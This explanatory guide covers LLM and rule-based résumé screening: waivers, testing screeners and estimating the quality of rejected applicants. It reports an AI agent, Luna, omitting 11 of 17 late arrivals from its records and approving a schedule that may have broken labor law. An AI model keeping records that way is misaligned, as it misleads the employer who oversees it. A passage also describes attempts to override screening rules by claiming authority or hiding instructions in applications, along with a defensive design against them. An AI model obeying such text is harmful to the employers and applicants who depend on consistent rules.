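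The skilled recruiter's waivers are clearly useful if the employer can hold 101 more interviews. Otherwise, each waiver takes an interview from an applicant who met all six rules, and 67% of those applicants are qualified. For at least 67% of the waived applicants to be qualified too, a recruiter who passes 70% of the qualified near misses could pass no more than about 18% of the unqualified ones, which is hard to do from a résumé. An employer with a fixed number of interviews should therefore grant few waivers, and only on strong evidence.

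Some rules should have no exceptions. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that following a rule strictly may be better if an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. TechFeed reports that Luna once approved a schedule of seven straight working days, which may have broken California labor law. If it did, Andon Labs would have been liable as the employer.

### What to write beside each rule

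The instruction "Reject applicants without a year of customer experience" does not tell an agent why the experience matters. A better instruction adds the reason: "New staff take calls alone after two weeks, so we want people who have already dealt with the public. Shop, reception, care and volunteer work all count." An agent can then recognize that work as a hospital porter is relevant and that a night-shift warehouse job probably is not. DiSorbo and colleagues did not test whether giving the reason for a limit makes models apply it more sensibly, so an employer should check the effect on its own applications before relying on this approach.

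An agent given only a purpose can also be too lenient. If it is told that the employer wants people who are good with the public, it may pass someone with no experience because of a warm cover letter. The instruction therefore needs to state what the agent should do when an applicant fails the rule. After the review of its criteria, the call centre might give its agent an instruction like the one below.

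| Rule | Purpose | If the applicant fails | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May legally work in the country by the first day | The law requires it | Reject | Nobody |
| Can work evening shifts | The vacancy covers evenings only | Reject | Nobody |
| One year of dealing with the public, paid or unpaid | New staff take calls alone after two weeks | Refer if this is the only failure | Head of the call centre |
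| Has kept records in a customer database, whatever its name | Staff update callers' details from the first day | Refer if this is the only failure | Head of the call centre |

The hiring manager might later find a way to offer day shifts. That would be a change to the rule, not a waiver, so it has to apply to everyone, including applicants the agent has already rejected because they couldn't work evenings.

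Ordinary software can apply the firm rules without a language model. It compares the answer on the form with the required value, and persuasion can't change the result. The agent can then focus on the flexible rules, where reading and interpretation help. The employer should send the full set of rules with every application so that the agent doesn't have to remember them. It should also forbid the agent to reject anyone for a reason that is not on the list. If the agent notices something else that seems to matter, such as a missed interview, it can report this to a person.

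Referral gives the agent a third option besides passing or rejecting an applicant, which the participants and models in the flour experiment did not have. Reading 229 near misses at five minutes each takes about 19 hours, and an employer that can't spare the time could start with the people who failed the rule it trusts least. The referral should quote the part of the application that bears on the failed rule and leave out any overall score, because a reviewer who sees a red mark first may simply confirm it, like the manager in the ICO's example.

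### Who may waive a rule

Roy and colleagues point out that the same instruction, to ignore a mandatory qualification and shortlist an applicant, is a valid exception when an authorized HR administrator gives it and an attack when an ordinary recruiter does. A screener that always refuses or always accepts such instructions, regardless of who gives them, will either block legitimate exceptions or let anyone override the rules.

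The agent shouldn't infer a person's authority from what they write. In Roy and colleagues' proposed design, the application checks who is logged in and passes that person's permissions to the model separately from the message, so typing "I am the head of HR" doesn't change the person's permissions. The applicant's documents count only as evidence, so instructions hidden in them can't alter a rule. When the researchers stated the permissions explicitly and kept them apart from the other text, the share of unauthorized requests from insiders that succeeded fell from about 65% to 1%. That is still too many for a rule that the law requires, so the application itself should block waivers of such rules.

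Permission to waive a screening rule should go to someone who is accountable for how the hire turns out and knows the work well enough to judge what could make up for a missing qualification. Small employers may have only one person who could hold it. A recruiter with 60 vacancies has a reason to waive a rule whenever a post is hard to fill. The hiring manager knows the job but may want to hire a friend, so a second person should approve a waiver for anyone the manager already knows.

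Limiting the number of exceptions also helps. If the head of the call centre may waive a rule for only 20 applicants per vacancy, that manager has a reason to save the waivers for the strongest cases. Frankel's model supports this kind of limited freedom, and the employer can grant it without knowing exactly how well each rule predicts performance.

A manager who rejects an applicant for a bad feeling about the cover letter, even though the applicant met every rule, is making an exception just as much as one who advances an applicant who failed a rule. Employers seldom require the manager to get permission or give a reason for such a rejection, and it gets lost among the ordinary ones. The same person should have to approve both kinds of exception.

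### Recording a waiver as a waiver

An agent or recruiter who wants to pass an applicant can usually mark the rule as met by reading it loosely. For example, they might count a year of babysitting towards "three years in a similar post". The applicant gets the same interview as they would through a recorded exception, but is now on file as a qualified person who met the rule, so the employer can't use the case to learn whether the rule was needed.

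Luna's records had this fault. According to TechFeed, it formally logged only six of the worker's 17 late arrivals and did not record the other 11. Each omission was a small waiver of the attendance policy. The worker was late three times out of four, but anyone who relied on the log would have seen only an occasional problem.

A useful record of a waiver lists the rule the applicant failed, the evidence the reviewer thought made up for it, who granted the waiver, and the date. The reviewer should write down the reason before the interview, because afterwards it is too easy to believe they had already noticed whatever went well. The agent can draft the entry, but it should leave the failed rule marked as failed.

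These records quickly show which rules reject too many suitable people. In the running example, each rule has about 38 near misses, applicants who fail that rule and no other. If the reviewer waives the gap rule for 30 of its 38 and the experience rule for four, the gap rule is rejecting people the employer wants to see, and it would be simpler to drop it than to keep waiving it.

It takes much longer to learn whether the waivers were wise. Suppose 80% of ordinary hires stay for two years, but only 60% of those hired through a waiver do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would need about 80 hires of each kind. An employer that makes ten hires a year, three of them through waivers, would take more than 25 years to reach 80 waiver hires. It can shorten the wait by pooling similar jobs or by using an earlier outcome, such as how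 many calls a new employee can resolve without help after three months.

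## Testing a screener before it is used

An employer can find many of a screen's faults in a few days of testing, before the screen rejects anybody. The tests need a few dozen résumés and a copy of the screen, set up exactly as it will run. They don't need records of past hiring decisions, so an employer that has just bought its software can run the tests.

### Current employees' old applications

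The simplest test is to run good current employees' old applications through the whole screen, as the manager in the AngularJS story did with his own CV. The auditor should pick the employees by the employer's outcome measures before looking at any applications. The auditor should also use each application as first submitted, because an updated résumé would include experience gained in the job itself.

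Suppose the call centre picks 30 of its best staff. Eighteen applied through the careers page while the six old rules were in force, so they are bound to pass and the auditor leaves them out. The other 12 joined before the rules existed or through a recruiter who added them by hand. Seven of those 12 fail at least one rule. With only 12 people, the true failure rate among such staff could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. Even 28% would be a good reason to re-examine the rules those seven failed.

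The auditor should then run the old job applications of employees who have performed poorly through the screener. If it passes five of 12 good employees and five of 12 poor ones, the test provides no evidence that it can tell the two groups apart.

Testing a screener on employees' old applications can mislead, because many employees wrote theirs before AI writing tools were common, and an LLM screener that favors polished prose may mark them down for style. Running a reworded copy of the same application will show whether style is the cause.

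### One résumé, eight versions

In the other tests, the auditor changes a résumé in a known way and checks whether the result changes as it should. Suppose the call centre is considering an LLM screener that scores each résumé from 0 to 100 and rejects anything below 65. The auditor takes the old application of one of the call centre's best employees, who had worked for two years at a hotel reception desk and kept guests' records in a booking database.

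A language model often gives the same CV a slightly different score each time, so the auditor first needs to measure this variation. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score 572 CVs seven times each, and the standard deviation of a CV's scores averaged 4.1 points out of 100. At that level, two single scores of the same CV can differ by as much as 11 points by chance (1.96 × 4.1 × √2). If the auditor averages ten scores for each version of a CV, a difference of more than about 3.6 points between the averages is probably real (1.96 × 4.1 × √(2/10)).

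The invented results below are averages of ten scores.

| Version of the résumé | What the score should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 72 |
| Booking database removed | Fall, and the applicant should not pass | 66 |
| Hotel job replaced by night shifts in a warehouse | Fall below 65 | 58 |
| A year of handling complaints added | Rise | 77 |
| "Booking database" changed to "computerized guest records" | Stay the same | 71 |
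| Bullet points changed to paragraphs | Stay the same | 70 |
| Same text in a two-column layout | Stay the same | 59 |
| Original, moved from first to last in a batch of 20 | Stay the same | 78 |

Without the database, the score falls as it should, but the applicant still passes more than half the time. The screener has in effect waived a requirement that only the head of the call centre may waive. An auditor who checked only whether the score fell would have missed this.

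The two-column layout lowers the employee's score by 13 points, enough to lose the interview. To find the cause, the auditor compares the text that the software extracted with the original. If the parser has run the two columns together and attached the hotel job's dates to a school, the employer needs a better parser, and rewriting the instructions to the model won't help. The employer can more easily fix the six-point gain from going last in the batch by having the model score each résumé separately.

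Even the original, which averaged 72 with a standard deviation of 4.1, would score below the cut-off of 65 about 4% of the time. An applicant whose scores averaged 67 with the same spread would fail nearly a third of the time. The employer can reduce these chance rejections by scoring anyone near the cut-off several times and averaging the results.

Testing one résumé can reveal a fault, but it can't establish that a screener is sound. The auditor should repeat the exercise with strong, borderline and weak résumés, most of them close to the cut-off, where small changes matter. If 50 such comparisons all come out right, the screener could still get up to about 6% of similar comparisons wrong (roughly 3 ÷ 50).

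### Pairs with a known better candidate

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of test on a much larger scale in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They started with 186 real job descriptions, mostly for technology and sales jobs. For each one, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones. It then changed one, two or three qualifications, either removing required ones to make a weaker version or adding preferred ones to make a stronger version. Since one candidate in each pair had every qualification the other had and more, the researchers knew which was better without asking a recruiter. They also made equal pairs by rewording a résumé and giving the two copies different names or awards, so the data can also be used to test for group differences.

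The screener sees both résumés and may choose one or decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues calculate two measures:

- Criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the screener chooses the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs
- Discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the screener declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs

If a screener chooses the better candidate in 88 of 100 unequal pairs and declines in 38 of 40 equal ones, it scores 0.88 and 0.95. An auditor needs both numbers. A screener that always declined would score 0 and 1, and one that flipped a coin would score about 0.5 and 0. (In personnel psychology, "criterion validity" involves job performance, which this measure leaves out.)

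| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Share of errors in which it chose the weaker candidate | Discriminant validity, software engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 7% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 6% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 12% | 0.37 |
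| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 16% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 6% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 65% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 7% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 6% | 0.96 |

The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude wrote, and the higher figure is for résumés that Gemini wrote. Most models recognized a gap of three qualifications nearly every time but often failed to recognize a gap of one, the size that matters for near misses.

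How an employer handles undecided pairs can matter more than how often the screener picks the better candidate. On average across all the unequal pairs, Llama 3.1 8B chose the better candidate slightly more often than the larger Llama 3.3 70B (73% against 67%). But it chose the weaker candidate in about 18% of pairs, while the larger model did so in about 2% and declined to choose in the rest. An employer that refers undecided cases to a recruiter would be much better off with the larger model, but one that forces a choice loses this protection against picking the weaker candidate.

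Some of the models' errors are debatable. In one pair, the added qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard, the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined to choose. An applicant with enough experience meets that requirement without a degree, so declining may have been correct. In another pair, the better candidate's only advantage was a sentence claiming curiosity and passion for new technology. Six of nine models gave no credit for that sentence, and many recruiters wouldn't either.

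Other results suggest that these scores overstate how well the models would do in real use. Criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average when the researchers used a small set of real résumés posted on Reddit, edited in the same way. Models also did worse in the 28 cases where a qualification appeared only in the summary at the top of a résumé, choosing correctly about two-thirds of the time.

The wording of the employer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When a person rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineers fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89. The new wording made the model much more likely to decline. An employer therefore needs to test the exact prompt it will use, because a published score for the same model is only a rough guide.

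### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

Many employers ask a model for a verdict or a score on each résumé rather than a comparison of two people, and the form of the question affects how much the model detects. Roy and colleagues tested this by adapting Castleman's method to 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Each job had a baseline résumé that met the requirements, seven versions with one to three required qualifications removed, and seven with one to three preferred ones added. Four models each judged all 210 résumés 20 times.

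The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgment fell after the researchers removed required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist or reject, one removed | Score, one removed | Shortlist or reject, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
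| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

Scores from 0 to 100 reflected missing qualifications far better than verdicts did. The comparison somewhat favors scores, because any fall counted, however small, and an average score can fall by chance in about half of the jobs. But chance can't explain why scores fell in 13 or 14 of the 14 jobs. When giving verdicts, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted applicants for 12 of the 14 jobs just as often after the applicants had lost three qualifications the job required.

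Asking for a checklist did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers removed a required qualification, DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked it as absent 87% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 did so only 26% of the time. An employer that applies a fixed rule to a model's checklist should test the checklist itself, because the rule can act only on what the model marks as absent.

The same score can also mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's verdicts and found 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. If an employer kept its cut-off at 65 when it switched from MiniMax-M3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would go from rejecting some people MiniMax-M3 would shortlist to passing some people DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reject.

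Models can also weigh the same requirement very differently. For the backend engineer, removing experience with databases lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 4. Removing experience with automated testing should have lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score but raised it by 2 points.

When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest did best when it was listed last. An employer that uses a model to compare résumés should run each pair in both orders and treat the pair as undecided if the answer changes.

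The intended order of the résumés is somewhat uncertain. Fifteen people with experience in the fields made 186 judgments about the edited résumés, and 79.6% of those judgments matched the researchers' view of which version was stronger. The form highlighted the edits, so people did not disagree simply because they missed the changes.

### The same facts, presented differently

A screener that recognizes better candidates may still be swayed by how a résumé is presented. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: plain bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a version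 with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. An automatic check discarded five of the 510 résumés because the rewriting had not preserved the facts.

Each model scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores afterward. They measured validity as the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. They also counted how often the result of comparing two candidates changed when both résumés were put in another form.

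| Screener | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (keyword matching) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

The most valid model reversed 29.6% of its paired decisions when only the presentation changed. Some of those reversals did no harm, because six candidates make 15 pairs, and in three of them the two candidates are equally qualified. But even if every comparison between equal candidates had reversed, that would account for only about 204 of the 296 reversals in 1,000 comparisons, so at least one in nine comparisons between unequal candidates must have reversed too. A reversal can also correct a mistake, and Chen and Xiao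 present the rate as a measure of instability, not error. They report no repeated scores for unchanged résumés, so ordinary variation may explain some of the reversals.

The keyword methods' decisions barely changed when résumés were rewritten, but the methods gave the stronger candidate the higher score in fewer than half of the pairs. The decisions were stable partly because the rewritten résumés kept most of the key phrases, which real applicants often don't do.

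The researchers also broke down Qwen2.5-7B's reversals by type of change. Jumbled layout reversed 47% of comparisons, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and extra words 25%. If other models behave similarly, an auditor with little time should begin with layout. Applicants may not know when theirs has gone wrong.

### Identical CVs on two commercial platforms

Employers mostly buy a finished product that combines the model with a parser, a prompt, a scoring formula and a filter. In January and February 2026, Privacy International tested two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, by signing up for free trials as an employer. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the group posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to each. Two of its staff served as the applicants.

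On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal's scores for the technologist's own CV were more consistent, with eight of ten copies receiving a match of 28%. The technologist also applied with a CV written by ChatGPT, which had a placeholder in square brackets in place of the degree. It scored higher than the real CV, but identical copies received both 55% and 78%.

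The group then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two technologists with a score of 2.83 went into the rejected folder, but others with the same score did not. Three legal officers ended up in no folder, including one who had scored 7 and should have gone through to interview. The fault lies in the step after scoring, so an auditor who checked only the scores would have missed it. A test should follow each application to its final folder or email.

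Knockout questions need testing with the answers real people give. Privacy International asked a technologist which programming languages they knew and set the expected answer as Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The technologist listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, which covers three of the five, and got one star out of four and the label "No match". The annex suggests other answers to test, such as "Yeah" where the employer expects "Yes", and "n/a" where it expects "No".

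Talenteria (2026) replied that the tests had used GPT-4-generation models, that the product now runs on GPT-5 models with new scoring logic, and that recruiters can now override a score. It said knockout questions are meant for strict requirements such as a licence, and that human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Manatal, which labelled its AI features as beta, did not reply. The tests used two people's CVs and two jobs, so they can't show how often either product goes wrong, and the results may not hold for the current versions.

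According to the reply, Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and a release may change the model or the scoring logic. A test run in March may therefore not show much about how the screen treats applicants in May. The employer should keep a fixed set of test résumés and run it again after every change to the model, the prompt or the product. If possible, it should also ask the vendor not to update the screen while a vacancy is open, so that all applicants face the same standard.

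### Newer models

An employer would no longer choose most of the models in these experiments. Castleman's models date from 2024 and 2025, and Chen and Xiao used only small open models. Roy and colleagues tested newer models, but only ones with publicly downloadable weights.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models on CVs for 11 jobs. Over seven runs on unchanged CVs, GPT-6 Luna departed from its usual pass-or-fail result 5.6% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 1.7% of the time. The models' shortlists were much less stable. In an average run, 29.6% of the CVs that belonged in Luna's top five dropped out, as did 18.3% of those in Sol's. Strong candidates often have nearly equal scores, so a small change in score can change who makes the top five.

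The researchers also used 1,759 pairs of jobs and CVs from a public dataset that labels each pair as a fit or not. With a cut-off tuned on other jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of the fitting candidates and wrongly passed 28% of the others. At those rates, it would pass 92 of the hypothetical employer's 200 qualified applicants and 224 of the 800 others, so only 29% of those who passed would be qualified. The figure for the six knockout rules was 67%, though those rules are invented and better than many real ones. The dataset's labels may also be unreliable, which would make any model look worse.

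An employer that tested only for consistency would have picked a model called Laya, which gave each CV exactly the same score on every run but was barely better than chance at telling suitable CVs from the rest.

Similar results come from China. *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could judge whether candidates fitted particular jobs. All of them scored below 71%, when guessing would score 50%. The correct answers were based on recruiters' behavior and experts' opinions, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with a recruiter who was wrong.

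Pagan, Ebling and colleagues ran a larger experiment for *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), in which nine models scored 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Repeated scores varied by half a point or less on a scale from 1 to 10, which is about as much as GPT-6 Luna's 4.1 points out of 100. The models also ranked candidates in nearly the same order as one another. The two experiments differ mainly in where they looked for the effects of this variation, which hardly matters across a whole pool but can change who gets in at the edge of a shortlist.

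Pagan and colleagues also varied which AI model wrote each candidate's cover letter. In the worst combination, the choice of writing tool alone put weaker candidates ahead of about two of the 25 strong ones. Newer models are therefore still sensitive to presentation, though far less than Chen and Xiao's small models if the two measures are at all comparable. These later experiments didn't add or remove single qualifications, so they don't show whether newer models still overlook a difference of one qualification.

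### A bad rule applied perfectly

Every test that changes a résumé assumes that the job description is correct. If the call centre keeps its old degree requirement, a screener that applies the posting perfectly will pass all of these tests and still reject every good applicant without a degree. Castleman and colleagues call one candidate better than another if the candidate has more of what the posting asks for. They describe good results on their measures as necessary but not sufficient.

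The pairs also leave out the hardest choices, because in each one the better candidate matches the other on everything and has something extra. A recruiter more often has to choose between somebody with three years of experience but no database skills and somebody with database skills but no experience. The right answer depends on which quality matters more for the work, and that may not be clear from the job description.

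Only the test on current employees uses evidence of job performance. If the company has ever hired people without degrees, this test can show that the degree rule rejects qualified people.

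## Finding out how rejected applicants would have done

An employer knows how well the people it hired performed, but it didn't choose them at random, and it has no results for the people it rejected. Economists call this the "selective labels" problem.

Staff records can therefore make a useful criterion look useless. Suppose a call centre asks for three years of experience, but its manager waives the rule for applicants who interview very well. The few inexperienced people it hires are unusually good in other ways, so they may do as well as their experienced colleagues even if experience helps. The employer would then wrongly conclude that it doesn't. If the manager never waives the rule, the employer has no inexperienced staff to compare with the experienced ones.

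Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) faced this problem in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. Among those who got an interview, people with the kind of résumé that recruiters usually chose were no more likely to get the job than the others. Data on the interviewed applicants can't show whether the recruiters judged résumés badly or judged them well and had already removed the weakest applicants.

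Some software vendors guess how rejected applicants would have done. One common method, according to Li and colleagues, counts every applicant who had no interview as a failure, and another trains the model to predict whom recruiters will interview. Both methods treat past rejections as correct. If the vendor then tests the model on the same records, the model scores higher for repeating an old false rejection.

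### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

When an employer hires by test score, the scores predict performance less well among the hires than among all applicants, and psychologists have a standard correction for this. Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, the hires' scores spread only about 41% as widely as the applicants', and the correlation among the hires falls to about 0.18. With 30 hires, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the employer would probably decide that the test doesn't work.

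The correction for this range restriction is:

R = r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

- R is the estimated validity among all applicants.
- r is the correlation among the people hired.
- U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores.

Here r is 0.18 and U is 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4, which brings R back to about 0.4.

The formula works only if the employer hired on this score alone. Each extra point must also add the same amount to performance at every level, including levels at which the employer hired nobody, and performance must vary as much among low scorers as among high scorers. If the employer also considered an interview, the formula usually corrects too little. Much of the argument between Sackett's team and its critics was about how large U is when an employer hired by other means.

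The correction can't make up for a small sample. With 30 hires, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, which the correction widens to about −0.4 to 0.8. The correction also doesn't help with a strict knockout rule, because every hire passed the rule and there is no correlation to correct. The employer has to look at the people it rejected.

### Reviewing a random sample of rejections

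The cheapest way to find out how rejected applicants would have done is to have people who know the work read some of their applications. The hypothetical employer has 888 rejected applications. The auditor draws 200 of these at random, mixes in 50 that passed, and removes every score and verdict. The reviewers judge each applicant against the employer's aim, not the job posting. At five minutes each, the 250 applications take about 21 hours.

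Hiding the verdicts matters a great deal, because knowing them can sway reviewers. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. Recruiters agreed with an algorithm's recommendations 85% of the time when they knew about them, but 60% of the time when they judged similar applicants without knowing. The experimenters hadn't told the recruiters how the algorithm worked or how well it performed.

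Suppose the reviewers find that 28 of the 200 rejected applicants, or 14%, were qualified. The 95% interval for that share is about 10% to 19%, so the screen rejected roughly 90 to 170 qualified people. If interviews show that 75 of the 112 applicants who passed are qualified, the screen rejects between about 55% and 69% of all qualified applicants. A smaller employer could review 50 rejections. If it found seven qualified people, it would estimate that the screen rejected about 60 to 230 qualified people. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the screen has a serious fault.

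A simple random sample spends most of the reviewers' time on people who fail several rules. Of the 200 applications, only about 52 would come from near misses, or about nine for each rule, too few to judge any single rule. The auditor can instead draw 100 from the 229 near misses and 100 from the other 659 rejections. If 35 of the first hundred and seven of the second are qualified, the estimate is:

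229 × 0.35 + 659 × 0.07 ≈ 126

This estimate is about as precise as the one from the simple sample, but the reviewers have seen about 17 near misses for each rule and found 35 qualified ones instead of about 18. The auditor has to weight the two groups as above, because 42 of the 200 applicants in the pooled sample are qualified, and applying that 21% to all 888 would give 186, which is far too many.

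### When the reviewers are wrong

The interval of 90 to 170 accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of the qualified applicants and wrongly approve 10% of the others. They would then approve about 40 of the 200 instead of 28, and the interval would be about 130 to 230, which excludes the true number, 125. Because most rejected applicants are unqualified, even a low rate of wrong approvals adds many people to the count.

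Mistakes on this scale are plausible. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), four professional evaluators scored the same 100 job interviews using the same scoring guide. The correlation between their scores was 0.66, which the researchers call high agreement, but two evaluators could still easily disagree about one person. Evaluators also tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for the rest, and their scores shifted with the time of day. Someone reading a résumé has less information than these evaluators had.

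An auditor can measure the reviewers' mistakes by slipping in old applications from employees whose performance the employer knows. If the reviewers approve 80% of the good employees and 10% of the poor ones, the auditor can correct the result:

true share = (share approved − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10)

An approval rate of 20% then becomes about 14%. This works only if reviewers make the same mistakes with rejected applicants as with applicants who were hired. The employer may also have few poor performers to include. Having two people judge each application separately also helps, because their disagreements show which kinds of applicant are hard to judge on paper.

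Even a perfect résumé review leaves some doubt, because it shows only who looks able to do the job. The remaining methods use results from interviews or work.

### Comparing applicants near a cut-off

An employer that screens by score can get some idea of how applicants just below its cut-off would have done by looking at those just above it. An LLM screener's scores vary from run to run, so the two groups should be much alike. If the cut-off is 65 and applicants who scored 65 to 69 do about as well in interviews as those who scored over 80, the cut-off is probably rejecting good people just below it. If hardly any of the 65-to-69 group succeed, lowering the cut-off would bring in few good applicants.

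This check uses records the employer already has. It should cover everyone interviewed. Looking only at hires brings back the original problem, because someone with a low score may have needed an outstanding interview to get the job.

A full comparison needs results for applicants above and below the cutoff, but rejected applicants usually have none. The comparison becomes possible when people below the cutoff can advance by another route. At the company in Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm flagged applicants with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer, while recruiters screened the rest in the usual way. Cowgill combined data on applicants near that cutoff with the experiment's random assignments and found that interviewers rated the algorithm's picks higher than the recruiters' picks on leadership and cultural fit, and about the same on general aptitude.

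The comparison fails if applicants or recruiters can manipulate who clears the cutoff. Applicants who know about a three-year rule may round 34 months up to 36, and recruiters may raise a favored applicant's score. To check for rounding, the auditor can count the applications at each month of experience. Unusually many at 36 and few at 34 and 35 suggest rounding, in which case the group just above the cutoff includes the less honest applicants from just below it. The results also apply only near the cutoff. They may support accepting applicants with 30 months of experience, but they are weak evidence about applicants with none. The method can't be used to test a degree requirement, because there is no group just below the cutoff.

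### Comparing strict and lenient screeners

When human recruiters screen applications, some pass more applicants than others, and an employer can use that difference as an experiment. Suppose two recruiters each receive 500 applications, assigned at random. The strict one passes 50, of whom 20 succeed in the interview. The lenient one passes 75, of whom 29 succeed. The 25 extra interviews led to nine extra successes, a rate of 36% compared with the strict recruiter's 40%. The strict recruiter therefore seems to be rejecting people who are nearly as good as those who pass.

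Li and colleagues used this method to test whether the company's recruiters rejected the weakest applicants. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random within types of job, and 54 of the recruiters had screened more than 50 each. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters were good at spotting weak résumés, the strict ones' interviewees should have got jobs more often. If anything, the lenient recruiters' interviewees got jobs slightly more often. The recruiters' choices looked poor even after allowing for the missing results of rejected applicants.

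The method relies on random assignment. If the lenient recruiter handles the jobs that are hardest to fill, the two recruiters' applicants differ from the start. The lenient recruiter must also be willing to pass everyone the strict one would, and must not affect the interview in other ways, such as by coaching people. The most common problem is having too few applications. In the two-recruiter example, chance alone could move the number of extra successes, nine, up or down by about 13, so the employer couldn't conclude much from 1,000 applications.

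When software applies the same rule to everyone, an auditor has no strict and lenient screeners to compare. A company's branches might use different cut-offs, but they probably also attract different applicants.

### Interviewing some rejected applicants at random

The most direct method is to let a few rejected applicants through at random and see how they do. The hypothetical employer could pick 40 of its 229 near misses at random and interview them along with the 112 who passed, without telling the interviewers which applicants had been rejected. About 14 of the 40 should be qualified. If each interview costs less than about $237, the test may recover its cost.

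Rejected applicants chosen at random can reveal more about a rule than those a manager lets through by waiver, who may do well because the manager chose them well. If the randomly chosen applicants do well, the rule is rejecting good people. The draw must be random, and it usually goes wrong when someone first removes the applicants who seem hopeless. The employer should leave out of the draw anyone who fails a rule that the law requires.

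Results on the job take much longer to collect than interview results. If the employer fills its 10 posts from the 75 qualified applicants who passed and the 14 drawn by lot, only one or two of the hires will come from the draw. Detecting a 20-point difference in retention would take about 80 hires from the draw, or about 50 rounds of hiring. In the meantime, the employer has to rely on interview results, which are also sometimes wrong.

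The company in Cowgill's experiment did something similar on a larger scale, but only with applicants its algorithm already favored. About 800 of roughly 40,000 applicants reached the algorithm's 10% mark. The company guaranteed interviews to a randomly chosen half of these and left the other half to its recruiters, who interviewed about 50% of them. About 80% of the guaranteed half were interviewed, and the rest withdrew. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

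The difference of 30 percentage points is made up of people the recruiters would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications, and 37% of them passed their interviews. At those rates, recruiters screening 400 such applicants would reject about 120, of whom about 44 would have passed. The algorithm's picks also wrote and deleted more code per day once hired, which is a rough measure of output but is taken from the job itself. The gains came mainly from unconventional applicants, including people who had no previous job, had no referral or had a degree from a less prestigious college.

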